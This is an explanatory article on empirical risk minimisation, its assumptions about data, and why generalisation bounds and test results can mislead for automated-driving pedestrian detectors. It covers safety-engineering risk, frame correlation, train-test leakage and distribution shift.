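# Empirical risk minimisation, its assumptions about data, and the safety of learned perception

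## What are empirical risk minimisation and safety risk?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a machine learning principle for choosing, from many models, the one with the lowest average error on a sample of data. Developers train most perception networks this way, including those that find pedestrians in an automated car's camera images. Safety engineering, which tries to keep machines from injuring people, also aims to minimise risk, but there the word means how often and how badly people are harmed. A pedestrian detector has to satisfy both disciplines because it is a machine learning model and part of a vehicle that can kill someone.

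### What a pedestrian detector receives and returns

In this example, a car has one forward-facing camera that delivers many images a second. A neural network receives each image as a list of about 6.2 million numbers, three colour values for each of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It turns the image into a list of rectangles, or boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software in the car tracks the boxes over time and determines whether to brake.

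Detection is one of several perception tasks. Another is segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that all such networks map one enormous space of numbers to another, and that there are too many possible mappings to comprehend or search exhaustively. Nobody can specify by hand which pixels make a pedestrian, so developers train networks on examples instead.

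An example is an image and its label, the answer that the network should give. For the detector, a human annotator typically draws a box around each pedestrian, and these boxes are the label. The label records what the annotator saw, so if the annotator overlooked a child between two parked cars, training will treat that part of the image as containing no pedestrian.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false negative is an object that the detector misses, and a false positive is an object that it reports where there is none. False positives can hurt people too, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. The two errors trade off against each other because the car's software acts only on boxes whose score exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers some missed pedestrians but also lets through more lamp posts and shadows mistaken for people.

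### Loss, learning risk and empirical risk

Training uses a loss function to measure how wrong a single prediction is. The resulting number is the loss. Two loss functions are very common, and a detector often uses some version of each.

Cross-entropy suits classification. If the network gives the correct class a probability p, the loss is −ln p. When a pedestrian is present and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Squared error suits quantities, such as the position of the edge of a bounding box. If the prediction is h(x) and the label is y, the loss is (h(x) − y)². An edge four pixels out of place gives a loss of 16, and an edge eight pixels out gives a loss of 64.

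Both formulas depend only on the prediction and the label, so they leave out how fast the car is moving and whether the pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

What a developer would like to know is the average loss over all the images that the detector could meet. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give the standard notation. X stands for a random input (an image), Y for its label, h for the model and L for the loss function. The learning risk of the model is the expected value of its loss:

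R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

The E means an average in which each possible pair of image and label counts in proportion to its probability. Textbooks call this quantity simply "the risk", or the true, expected or population risk. Nobody can compute it for a real detector, because nobody has the probability distribution of street scenes. What the developer does have is a training sample of m examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), and with it a substitute, the empirical risk:

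R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model with the smallest empirical risk, in the hope that its learning risk will also be small. This relies on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. The proof that empirical risk then approaches learning risk requires further conditions.

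The factor 1/m determines how much each example counts. To keep the sum short, we can assume that the whole sample is four invented regions of a training image.

| What the region shows | Probability the network gives to the correct class | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in the car's lane, 10 metres ahead | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| A pedestrian behind a fence, 80 metres away | 0.1 | 2.30 |
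| A pedestrian standing on the pavement | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| A lamp post (correct class: "no pedestrian") | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The empirical risk is the sum of the losses divided by four, about 1.23. If the network improves from 0.1 to 0.9 on the pedestrian in the lane, the empirical risk falls to 0.68. The same improvement on the pedestrian behind the fence also reduces it to 0.68. If the network can make only one of these improvements, the empirical risk gives no reason to prefer the one for the pedestrian in the lane, whom the car is about to hit.

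Empirical risk minimisation gives every example's loss the same weight, although a hard example contributes more than an easy one for as long as the network gets it wrong. Because the weights are equal, a kind of scene can gain influence over the total loss only by appearing more often in the sample or by being harder. Abrecht and colleagues describe this equal weighting as typical of machine-learning applications, with cross-entropy and squared error as their examples.

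To minimise the loss, the training software computes it on a few examples and uses calculus to work out how each parameter affected it (back-propagation). It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

### Where the principle came from

The theory of ERM is largely the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked together at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow in the 1960s. In *Chervonenkis's Recollections*, Chervonenkis (2015) credited W. H. Highleyman with first treating learning as the minimisation of empirical risk, in 1962, though he thought Highleyman's justification rather "wild". He and Vapnik began in the autumn of 1962 with a problem that did not involve probability. A teacher sorts objects by one of N known rules, and the learner rules out every rule that disagrees with the teacher. They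 hoped that roughly log N examples would be enough to leave only the right rule, but then found a case that needed N − 1. In March 1963 they changed the problem so that the examples came independently from a constant but unknown distribution, and the learner needed only a rule that was nearly right under that same distribution. The logarithmic estimate then followed easily. They therefore adopted the i.i.d. assumption because it made a theorem possible, not because they had found that data behave that way.

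By July 1966 Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted their central result, which concerns when average losses in a sample come close to the true averages for all the candidate rules at once. They announced it in 1968 in a three-page note. Bottou (2013, *In hindsight*) regards this note as the true beginning of statistical learning theory. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) supplied the proofs.

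Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) discusses a five-layer neural network that colleagues had trained by back-propagation to read digits from US mail. The network learned from 9,709 examples by minimising empirical risk and got 5.1 per cent of its predictions wrong, against about 2.5 per cent for people. Variants that added something to the plain average did better. One used a form of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that is still in common use. Today's perception networks are far larger, but their training still mainly consists of minimising an average over a sample. Abrecht and colleagues, engineers at the car supplier Bosch, take ERM as the starting point for networks in automated driving.

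### The safety engineer's terms

Safety engineers start from harm, which means physical injury to people or damage to their health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and automotive standards define hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. A network that gives a pedestrian a score of 0.1 may lead to a hazard, such as the car failing to stop for that person, but the low score is not itself a hazard. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat an undesired outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a bounding box two pixels too far to the left is an error but not a safety matter.

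In safety engineering, risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Engineers estimate it from components such as exposure, which is how often a situation occurs in operation, and severity, which is how bad the harm is if an error in that situation leads to an accident. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, grades exposure from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability) and severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). It also grades controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

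Analysts working for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applied this scheme to automated lane centring, a function that steers a car to keep it in its lane. They drew up 48 driving situations from combinations of speed, type of road, manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. For each hazard they judged how common the situation was, what crash might follow, how badly it would injure people and whether anyone could prevent it. Even a hazard with the worst severity can receive a modest rating if the situation is rare or easy to control. At the higher levels of automation, where the analysts could no longer count on an attentive driver, every hazard they had identified received the most demanding rating in the standard.

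All of this assumes that we have specified where the car will drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. It can cover places, times of day, weather, types of road and the car's own speed. The running example might have an ODD of city streets in daylight, without snow, at up to 50 km/h. An ODD describes conditions in human terms, which are much coarser than the millions of pixel values the network receives, so two scenes within the same ODD can produce very different images.

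### From a missed stop sign to an accident

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. When a network misses a pedestrian, usually nothing has malfunctioned. The computer works and the software runs as its developers built it, but the answer is still wrong. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) gives the example of an automated car on a highway in good weather, well inside its ODD, that meets glare too strong for its front camera. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448. The first full edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was published in 2022, and ISO lists it as due for revision.

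The standard traces harm back through a chain of causes, which Abrecht and colleagues illustrate with a stop sign. Suppose a car comes to a junction with a kind of stop sign that was not in the training data. The unfamiliar sign is the triggering condition, the circumstance that starts the chain. It activates a functional insufficiency, an existing weakness in the network, which here is an inability to recognise signs unlike those in its training data. The network then fails to detect the stop sign, and this false negative is an output insufficiency. The rest of the car acts on that output and drives into the junction without stopping, which is hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle.

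The chain can stop at several points. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also requires a stop, the car still behaves correctly even though the output is wrong. If the car also carries a map that marks the junction, missing the sign may have no effect unless the map is wrong too. ISO (2022) calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning one that leads to hazardous behaviour only in conjunction with weaknesses elsewhere in the system. Maps don't mark pedestrians, so the detector in the running example lacks this backup. A car that runs the sign still injures nobody if the crossing road is empty or the other driver brakes in time.

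The same chain of events applies to false positives. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes on a highway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

The detector's two misses, of the pedestrian in the lane and the one behind the fence, each add the same amount to the empirical risk, 2.30 divided by m. On the safety engineer's scale, the first might be an S3, while the second would hardly be worth listing. Machine learning engineers and safety engineers would both describe their job as minimising risk, so Abrecht and colleagues, writing for readers from both fields, had to state which meaning they would use. A team can reduce learning risk for months while safety risk, the expected harm in operation, stays the same.

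## What does empirical risk minimisation assume about the data?

A low average loss on the training sample is useful only if the learning risk is low as well. Statistical learning theory provides a guarantee of this kind, and the simplest version has a proof short enough to follow step by step. The guarantee and its use in practice depend on five assumptions:

1. A fixed probability distribution of images and labels exists.
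2. The examples are independent of one another.
3. The examples come from the distribution that the model will meet in use.
4. The loss is bounded or light-tailed, meaning that very large losses are either impossible or extremely rare.
5. The average loss is what the developer cares about.

The McGill University course chapter *Empirical Risk Minimization* explains that i.i.d. sampling makes the average loss on the sample converge to the true average as the number of examples grows. But developers have only finitely many examples, so they need to know how far apart the two averages can be at a given sample size.

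### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose that the team has finished a simple classifier, which decides whether a region of an image contains a pedestrian. The team also has n labelled regions that played no part in building it. Each region scores 0 if the classifier is right and 1 if it is wrong. The empirical risk R_emp(h) is then the error rate that the team observes, and the learning risk R(h) is the error rate it would find with unlimited data. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that a large gap between them is unlikely:

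P(|R_emp(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof assumes that the distribution is fixed, so every score has the same expected value, R(h). If the distribution changed while the team was collecting the regions, the average score would mix old and new conditions, and there would be no single R(h) for it to approach.

The excess is the amount by which the total of the n scores exceeds its expected value. For any positive number s, if the excess is nε or more, then exp(s × excess) is at least exp(snε). A quantity that is never negative cannot often be much larger than its average (Markov's inequality), so the chance that the excess is nε or more is at most the average of exp(s × excess) divided by exp(snε). exp(s × excess) is a product with one factor for each region. Because the scores are independent, the average of this product is the product of the factors' averages, which is easier to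 work with.

Because the scores are bounded between 0 and 1, each factor is at most exp(s²/8), so the whole expression is at most exp(ns²/8 − snε). Setting s = 4ε minimises this bound, giving exp(−2nε²). The same argument bounds the probability that the total score falls short of its expected value by as much, and adding the two bounds gives the 2 in front.

If we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for n, we get n = ln(40)/(2ε²). To know the error rate to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs about 18,400 regions.

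Those 18,400 regions have to be independent. If they were all copies of one region, the observed error rate would be 0 or 1 however many copies there were. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) measured a less extreme case. They rebuilt a published system that finds blur, folds and pen marks in microscope images, and tested it on 24 slides. Pixels from the same slide have a lot in common, so the independent unit is the slide. Four slides held 70 per cent of the annotated pixels that counted towards the score. This reduced the effective sample size to 6.2, and the uncertainty interval for a single score on a scale from 0 to 1 was nearly 0.4 wide. Consecutive frames from a car's camera resemble one another in much the same way.

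The error rate always satisfies the boundedness assumption, but cross-entropy does not because it has no upper limit. If the loss can be as large as B instead of 1, the team needs B² times as many examples for the same ε. With no limit, a sample can miss most of the risk. Suppose the loss is 10,000 in one case out of 100,000 and zero otherwise. The average loss is 0.1, but a sample of 18,400 cases has an 83 per cent chance of containing no high-loss case, which makes the observed average zero. Versions of the inequality for unbounded losses require large values to be so rare that an example like this cannot arise.

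### Choosing among many models

ERM picks a model because of its low loss on the training sample, so the team can't treat that model as fixed in advance. If a million people each toss a fair coin 20 times, there is about a 61 per cent chance that at least one of them gets 20 heads, even though that person's coin is no different from the others. The model with the lowest empirical risk may likewise have been lucky.

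The union bound allows for this. It is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. In a class of M models, the chance that at least one has a gap of ε or more is therefore at most M × 2 exp(−2nε²). This step adds no assumption about the data, but M must be finite and the team must choose the class before seeing the sample.

| Largest gap (ε), with 95 per cent confidence | Examples needed for one fixed model | Examples needed for a class of a million models |
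|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18,400 | 87,500 |
| 0.0001 | 184 million | 875 million |

A million models require less than five times as many examples as one model, because the number required depends on M only through its logarithm. That number rises much faster with precision, and making ε a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as many examples.

With all the gaps below ε, the case for ERM takes one more line. Call the model that ERM chooses ĥ and the best model in the class h*. Then

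R(ĥ) < R_emp(ĥ) + ε ≤ R_emp(h*) + ε < R(h*) + 2ε

The middle step holds because ERM chose ĥ to minimise empirical risk. With ε = 0.01, the chosen model's error rate is less than two percentage points above that of the best model available, though that model may itself be poor.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of examples needed when errors are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also covers the realisable case, in which some model in the class makes no errors. The number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². If a model chosen from a million gets every training example right, about 1,700 examples are enough to put its true error rate below 1 per cent. For one fixed model with no errors, about 30,000 examples put the rate below 0.0001. These figures are much smaller than those in the table, but they still depend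 on the examples being i.i.d.

The proof does not use the conditions in which the car will drive. R(h) is an average over the distribution that produced the sample, so to treat it as a forecast for the road, the team has to assume that the road has the same distribution. If 5 per cent of what the car meets is unlike anything in the sampled distribution, a classifier with a learning risk of 1 per cent could be wrong on almost 6 per cent of everything it meets, and the sample would contain no sign of this.

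The team must also assume that the average loss is the right quantity to forecast. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, objects that the harm an error does to people may depend on the input, which the usual loss ignores. The theorem would hold equally well for a bounded loss that included this harm.

### Why the bounds fail for deep networks

The parameters of a neural network can vary continuously, so the class contains infinitely many models and the simple union bound is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a class can label n examples. A class shatters a set of examples if it contains a model for every possible combination of labels, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Once n exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings the class can produce grows only polynomially with n, so the shrinking exponential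 in Hoeffding's inequality eventually outweighs it.

A richer class usually contains a model with a lower empirical risk, but it also has a larger possible gap. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation to balance the two. The developer orders the classes by richness, finds the best model in each, and picks the one with the lowest sum of empirical risk and gap. Suppose there are 20,000 examples. The best of a thousand models has an empirical risk of 0.050, and the best of a trillion has 0.045. Their gaps are about 0.017 and 0.028, so the sums are 0.067 and 0.073, and the developer should choose the model from the smaller class. In practice, developers more often add a complexity penalty, such as weight decay, to the loss.

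For deep networks, this calculation gives a gap too large to be useful. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 11.7 million parameters. If a computer stores each one in 32 bits, the class is finite, with 2 to the power of 374 million members. CIFAR-10, a common set of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. The union bound then gives an ε of about 51, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. To bring ε down to 0.01, the developer would need 1.3 trillion images. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it is larger than the greatest possible loss, as *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines the term.

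A better way of counting would not be enough to fix this. Deep networks are flexible enough to fit training images with random labels perfectly. A class that flexible will also include networks that are right on every training image and wrong almost everywhere else. Such a network has an empirical risk of zero and a learning risk close to 1. A uniform bound holds for every model in the class at once, so it must be close to 1 for the good networks too. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) gives essentially this explanation for why bounds over a whole parameter space fail.

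The bound can remain uninformative even when it leaves out those bad networks and covers only the ones that training produces. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs examples in which all the classifiers produced by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, have very low test error. The standard two-sided uniform bound is still almost 1 when it counts only those classifiers. This proof covers particular constructions, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform bounds may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Many perception networks are trained with weight decay, so the negative result may not apply to them.

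### Test sets and recent theory

Developers can avoid these problems simply by keeping some images out of training and testing the finished network on them. Because the network is fixed before it is tested, M is 1 again and the number of parameters doesn't matter. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the observed one, with 95 per cent confidence. The advantage shrinks if the team uses the test set to choose between models. To compare a thousand finished networks and keep ε at 0.01, the team needs about 53,000 test images, instead of the 18,400 needed for one. If it designs each new network in response to the previous test scores, even 53,000 may be too few.

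In recent work, theorists have mostly tried to derive useful bounds from the training data. Leroux and colleagues describe work on bounds that cover only the networks training passes through on a given dataset. These bounds depend either on the geometry of this path and how strongly it depends on the data, or on how much the result would change if a few examples were different. They still assume i.i.d. data, and the main ones also assume a bounded loss.

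Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, avoid counting networks altogether. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network on each combination of four, so that the fifth part can serve as a test set. Their bound on the error of the network trained on all the data is the sum of three terms:

- the error of a very simple classifier, which gives each held-out image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer;
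- how often the simple classifier and the network trained on four parts disagree;
- how often that network and the network trained on all the data disagree, measured on fresh images without labels.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they obtained a bound of 13.0 per cent, against a test error of 4.7 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their best bound was 44.6 per cent, against a test error of 19.4 per cent. These results are a real improvement on 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy had a bound of about 17 per cent on handwritten digits, a much easier task, for a network with random noise in its parameters.

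But an ordinary test set is still better for a developer who only wants a guarantee. The fresh images for the third term were the 10,000 standard CIFAR-10 test images. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those images with their labels would have given a bound of about 6 per cent. The newer bound's advantage is that its three terms show where a network's errors come from. Göring and colleagues warn that it does not certify robustness or the safety of a deployed system.

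### Underspecification

Even a perfect estimate of the learning risk would not show which of many equally good networks the team has. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models with about the same loss on held-out data. They use the early weeks of an epidemic to explain what they found in deep learning. Case numbers in those weeks depend almost entirely on the growth rate, which combines how fast the disease spreads with how long people stay infectious. Many pairs of these values give the same growth rate and fit the early data equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

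To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting parameters and other arbitrary choices in training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

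The training sample contained few images like these, so the average loss hardly constrained what the networks did with them. Varshney had pointed out in 2016 that, in general, where the sample has no examples, a model's behaviour depends entirely on its inductive bias, the preferences built into its design and training method.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine, though the evidence is less uniform. The performance of ten networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The performance of ten networks for skin conditions also seemed to vary more within particular skin types, but for most of them the variation was consistent with sampling noise, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

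Some of the variation between seeds on any test set is noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated this noise from real differences between networks by training many of them, including 60,000 runs of one CIFAR-10 configuration. The runs in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half, so they had been lucky. Jordan then trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on the original distribution and 0.257 points on a collection of sketches. Seeds therefore make almost no difference to the learning risk, but noticeably more difference once the data change. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' main claim, although the effect is small compared with the one they found for pixelated images.

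The largest differences so far are in robustness to small changes in the input, which accuracy does not measure. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks, each from a different random seed, to read handwritten digits and stopped each one when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then used a program to try to prove, for 100 images, that no tiny change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. At one size of change, the proof succeeded for 54 per cent of images on average, with a standard deviation between seeds of 29 points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. A failed proof does not always mean that the network is fragile, because the program had a limit of five minutes per image, and ten seeds is a small sample. Still, a team that looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to choose one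 of these networks over another.

### Changed conditions, rare groups and single inputs

D'Amour and colleagues describe a test on i.i.d. data as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover data from a different distribution. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a known difference between two distributions, but Varshney points out that the developer may have no way of knowing which distribution the samples came from. Göring and colleagues report bounds for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, and present them as an extension to distribution shift. But they needed labelled images from ImageNet-V2 itself to compute those bounds, and a carmaker has no labelled images of conditions its cars haven't yet encountered.

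Rare groups are a problem even if the distribution stays the same. If people in wheelchairs make up 0.5 per cent of the pedestrians in the distribution, a detector that misses 1 per cent of all pedestrians could miss every person in a wheelchair. A test set large enough to measure the overall error rate may be far too small to measure the rate for a rare group. Among 18,400 independent pedestrians, a group with a share of 0.1 per cent would have about 18 members, and Hoeffding's inequality would determine that group's error rate only to within 32 percentage points.

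A model can perform much better on some groups of cases than on others. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a model for detecting enlarged hearts in medical images. An automated search divided the cases into 15 groups. The share of enlarged hearts that the model detected ranged from 10 per cent in one group to 98 per cent in another, and it differed significantly in 7 of the 15. Searching for groups tends to turn up extreme ones, so this range probably overstates the typical difference. Even so, the gaps between these groups were larger than those between the usual groups based on recorded patient data.

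The average error rate gives very little information about a single input. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the established term predictive multiplicity for cases where models with nearly equal error rates give different answers to the same input. Any two of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks disagreed on about 16 per cent of the ordinary ImageNet test images. Jordan's 60,000 networks were right about 94 per cent of the time on average, but only 36 per cent of them classified one particular test picture correctly.

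## Do the data of perception systems meet these assumptions?

Driving data break the assumptions about sampling in several ways, often measurably. Cameras record long runs of nearly identical images. Cars drive in places and weather that the recordings hardly covered, and traffic keeps changing after training ends. The most dangerous events are largely missing from the data. A team can reduce some of these problems by splitting its data differently or recording more varied scenes.

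### Consecutive frames are near copies

If a camera records ten images a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between frames, and at a red light it doesn't move at all. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next.

The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish, who worked it out for surveys that sample people in clusters. Suppose that each clip has k frames, that the score on a single frame has variance σ², and that the scores of two frames from the same clip have correlation r. The variance of the clip's total score is then

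kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²

Independent frames would give only kσ². The rest comes from the k(k − 1) pairings of one frame with another, and it makes the variance 1 + (k − 1)r times as large. A set of n frames is therefore worth only

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. The correlation r is also the share of the total variance that lies between clips and not within them.

A dataset of 100,000 frames in 500 clips has a k of 200. If r is 0.5, the frames count as about 1,000 independent ones. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error rate to within 0.4 percentage points for 100,000 independent frames, but only to within 4.3 for 1,000. Doubling the camera's frame rate would add another 100,000 frames, but these would count as only two or three more independent ones, so the only effective remedy is to record more clips.

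The value of r is rarely known. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical research, gives an example with 600 rows of data, 20 from each subject. Rows from the same subject have a correlation of 0.6, so the 600 rows count as about 48 independent ones. The guide advises researchers to judge sample size mainly by the number of subjects, which here is 30.

A correlation of 0.5 may be pessimistic for some tasks. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) evaluates models that predict what happens next in a video, using 27,000 trials from 704 videos. It resamples whole videos 10,000 times to measure how much the scores vary. The uncertainty intervals this gives are up to 2.12 times as wide as those that treat every trial as independent. A ratio of 2.12 corresponds to a design effect of about 4.5 and a correlation of about 0.09. At that correlation, the 100,000 frames in the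 example would count as about 5,300 independent frames.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show that the choice of independent unit can determine whether a test gives a definite answer. They trained car detectors for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The detectors discard any predicted box whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Patel and Jung chose thresholds in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the share of wrong boxes stayed below a limit in another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as independent, but only 5 did when they counted each recorded sequence as one unit.

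Even if no errors occur, it takes 299 independent units to show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 1 per cent. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames, but they come from only 150 sequences of about 20 seconds each. Counting each sequence as one independent unit gives 150 units, which may be too low because the frames within a sequence add some information, or too high because some sequences are parts of the same drive.

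### Leakage between training and test sets

Correlated test frames make a score less certain without raising it on average, but leakage makes it too high. Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the network during training, for example because a team shuffles all its frames and splits them at random. One frame of a street then goes into the training set and the next into the test set, so the network can score well by memorising the background. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes this problem in VisDrone, a set of drone videos recorded over cities.

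Medical imaging has the same problem. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) cites work on brain scans in which accuracy was higher when slices from one patient appeared in both the training and test sets than when researchers split the data by patient. The paper also reviews 30 studies of image classifiers for waste, of which 20 split the data image by image and nine did not describe their split.

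The usual remedy is to split the data by a larger unit. Abrecht and colleagues point out that Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, puts each city in only one of the training, validation and test sets. A network therefore can't improve its results on the test images by memorising streets from the training images.

Splitting by drive is weaker, because cars return to the same roads. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines online mapping, in which a network draws the lanes and kerbs around the car from its sensor data. In nuScenes, more than 80 per cent of the validation and test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, over 40 per cent did. When the researchers separated the sets geographically, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision (mAP). This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of real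 objects a network finds with the share of its detections that are correct, averaged over classes. Mapping is probably close to the worst case, because kerbs stay where they are while the pedestrians on a street change.

Collections of separate photographs leak much less. Using the stricter of two criteria, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that 1.58 per cent of ImageNet's validation images also appear in its training set. The figure for OpenImages was 0.05 per cent. An overlap of 1.58 per cent can raise a network's accuracy by at most 1.58 percentage points.

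Software can search for near copies by comparing perceptual hashes, short codes that are alike for similar images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its use on driving data. The hashes may still fail to match two pictures of the same junction taken on different days. Engineers seem to rely more on experience than on tools. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers and data specialists at a carmaker. All knew of leakage in some form, but machine learning engineers thought of it in terms of splitting data, and design and verification engineers in terms of scenario coverage. The interviewees often discovered leakage because a result looked odd. The sample is small and comes from one company, but the interviews suggest how a flawed split could pass between departments without anyone checking it.

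### Two distributions: descriptions and pixels

Whether the road has the same distribution as the training data depends on which distribution we mean. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two. The ODD distribution describes the frequency of things people can put into words, such as rain, roundabouts or wheelchair users. The sensor data distribution gives the probabilities of the pixel values. Engineers use the ODD distribution to plan their recordings, but the network receives only pixels.

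Training data can come from the same conditions in which a system operates and still differ from the data it receives. If a carmaker switches to a cheaper camera, the streets and the weather stay the same, but every image changes. Abrecht and colleagues use the term domain mismatch for differences that arise from how developers capture, process or supply the data. Synthetic images are another common cause of domain mismatch.

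A dataset's written description of the operating conditions can also be correct even when the data contain those conditions in the wrong proportions. LARD, a dataset for automated aircraft landing, consists mainly of runway images from Google Earth, because labelled footage of real landings is scarce. Its developers defined an ODD and took the images from positions inside a cone in front of the runway. *LARD 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that this sampling produced unrealistic landing scenarios, which made it hard to judge how a model would perform in operation. The new version narrows the cone and divides it into segments.

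In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input stays the same:

P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), while P_train(Y | X) = P_use(Y | X)

Images of pedestrians in heavy winter coats become more common in January, but their correct label stays the same. This change would not harm a network that classified every possible image correctly. But ERM fits the network to the images in the sample, and its answers on other images depend on arbitrary details of training, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with their 50 networks.

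When a dataset mixes several sources, a network can also learn to use an example's source to predict its label. In the "Name That Dataset" experiment, a network trained to recognise which collection a picture came from did so with high accuracy. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, use the term provenance shift for a change in how strongly an example's source predicts its label. Suppose a team buys most of its pictures of wheelchair users from another company. The network could learn to associate the look of that company's camera images with wheelchairs, a clue that is missing on the road. Tan and colleagues' experiments used text, so they don't show how often this happens in perception.

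### Accuracy lost across cities, weather and cameras

In *CCF*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that combines lidar and cameras on 226 nuScenes scenes, all from Singapore on clear days. Under those conditions it reached 68.4 mAP. The score fell to 47.4 in Boston, 41.9 in rain and 42.9 at night.

The score for night exaggerates the loss because it is an average over all ten classes, and the night scenes contain no buses, trailers or construction vehicles. If those three classes count as zero, the average over the other seven is about 61. The loss in rain is harder to attribute to the rain itself because, as Patel and Jung note, rainy and clear nuScenes scenes also differ in location and traffic.

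Performance can drop more between datasets, since almost everything changes at once. In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that estimate the three-dimensional position of vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles from a single front camera. StreamPETR, an existing detector they trained on nuScenes, scored 26.5 mAP on that dataset, but only 4.8 on Waymo's, 5.0 on Lyft's and 8.2 on ONCE, which comes from China.

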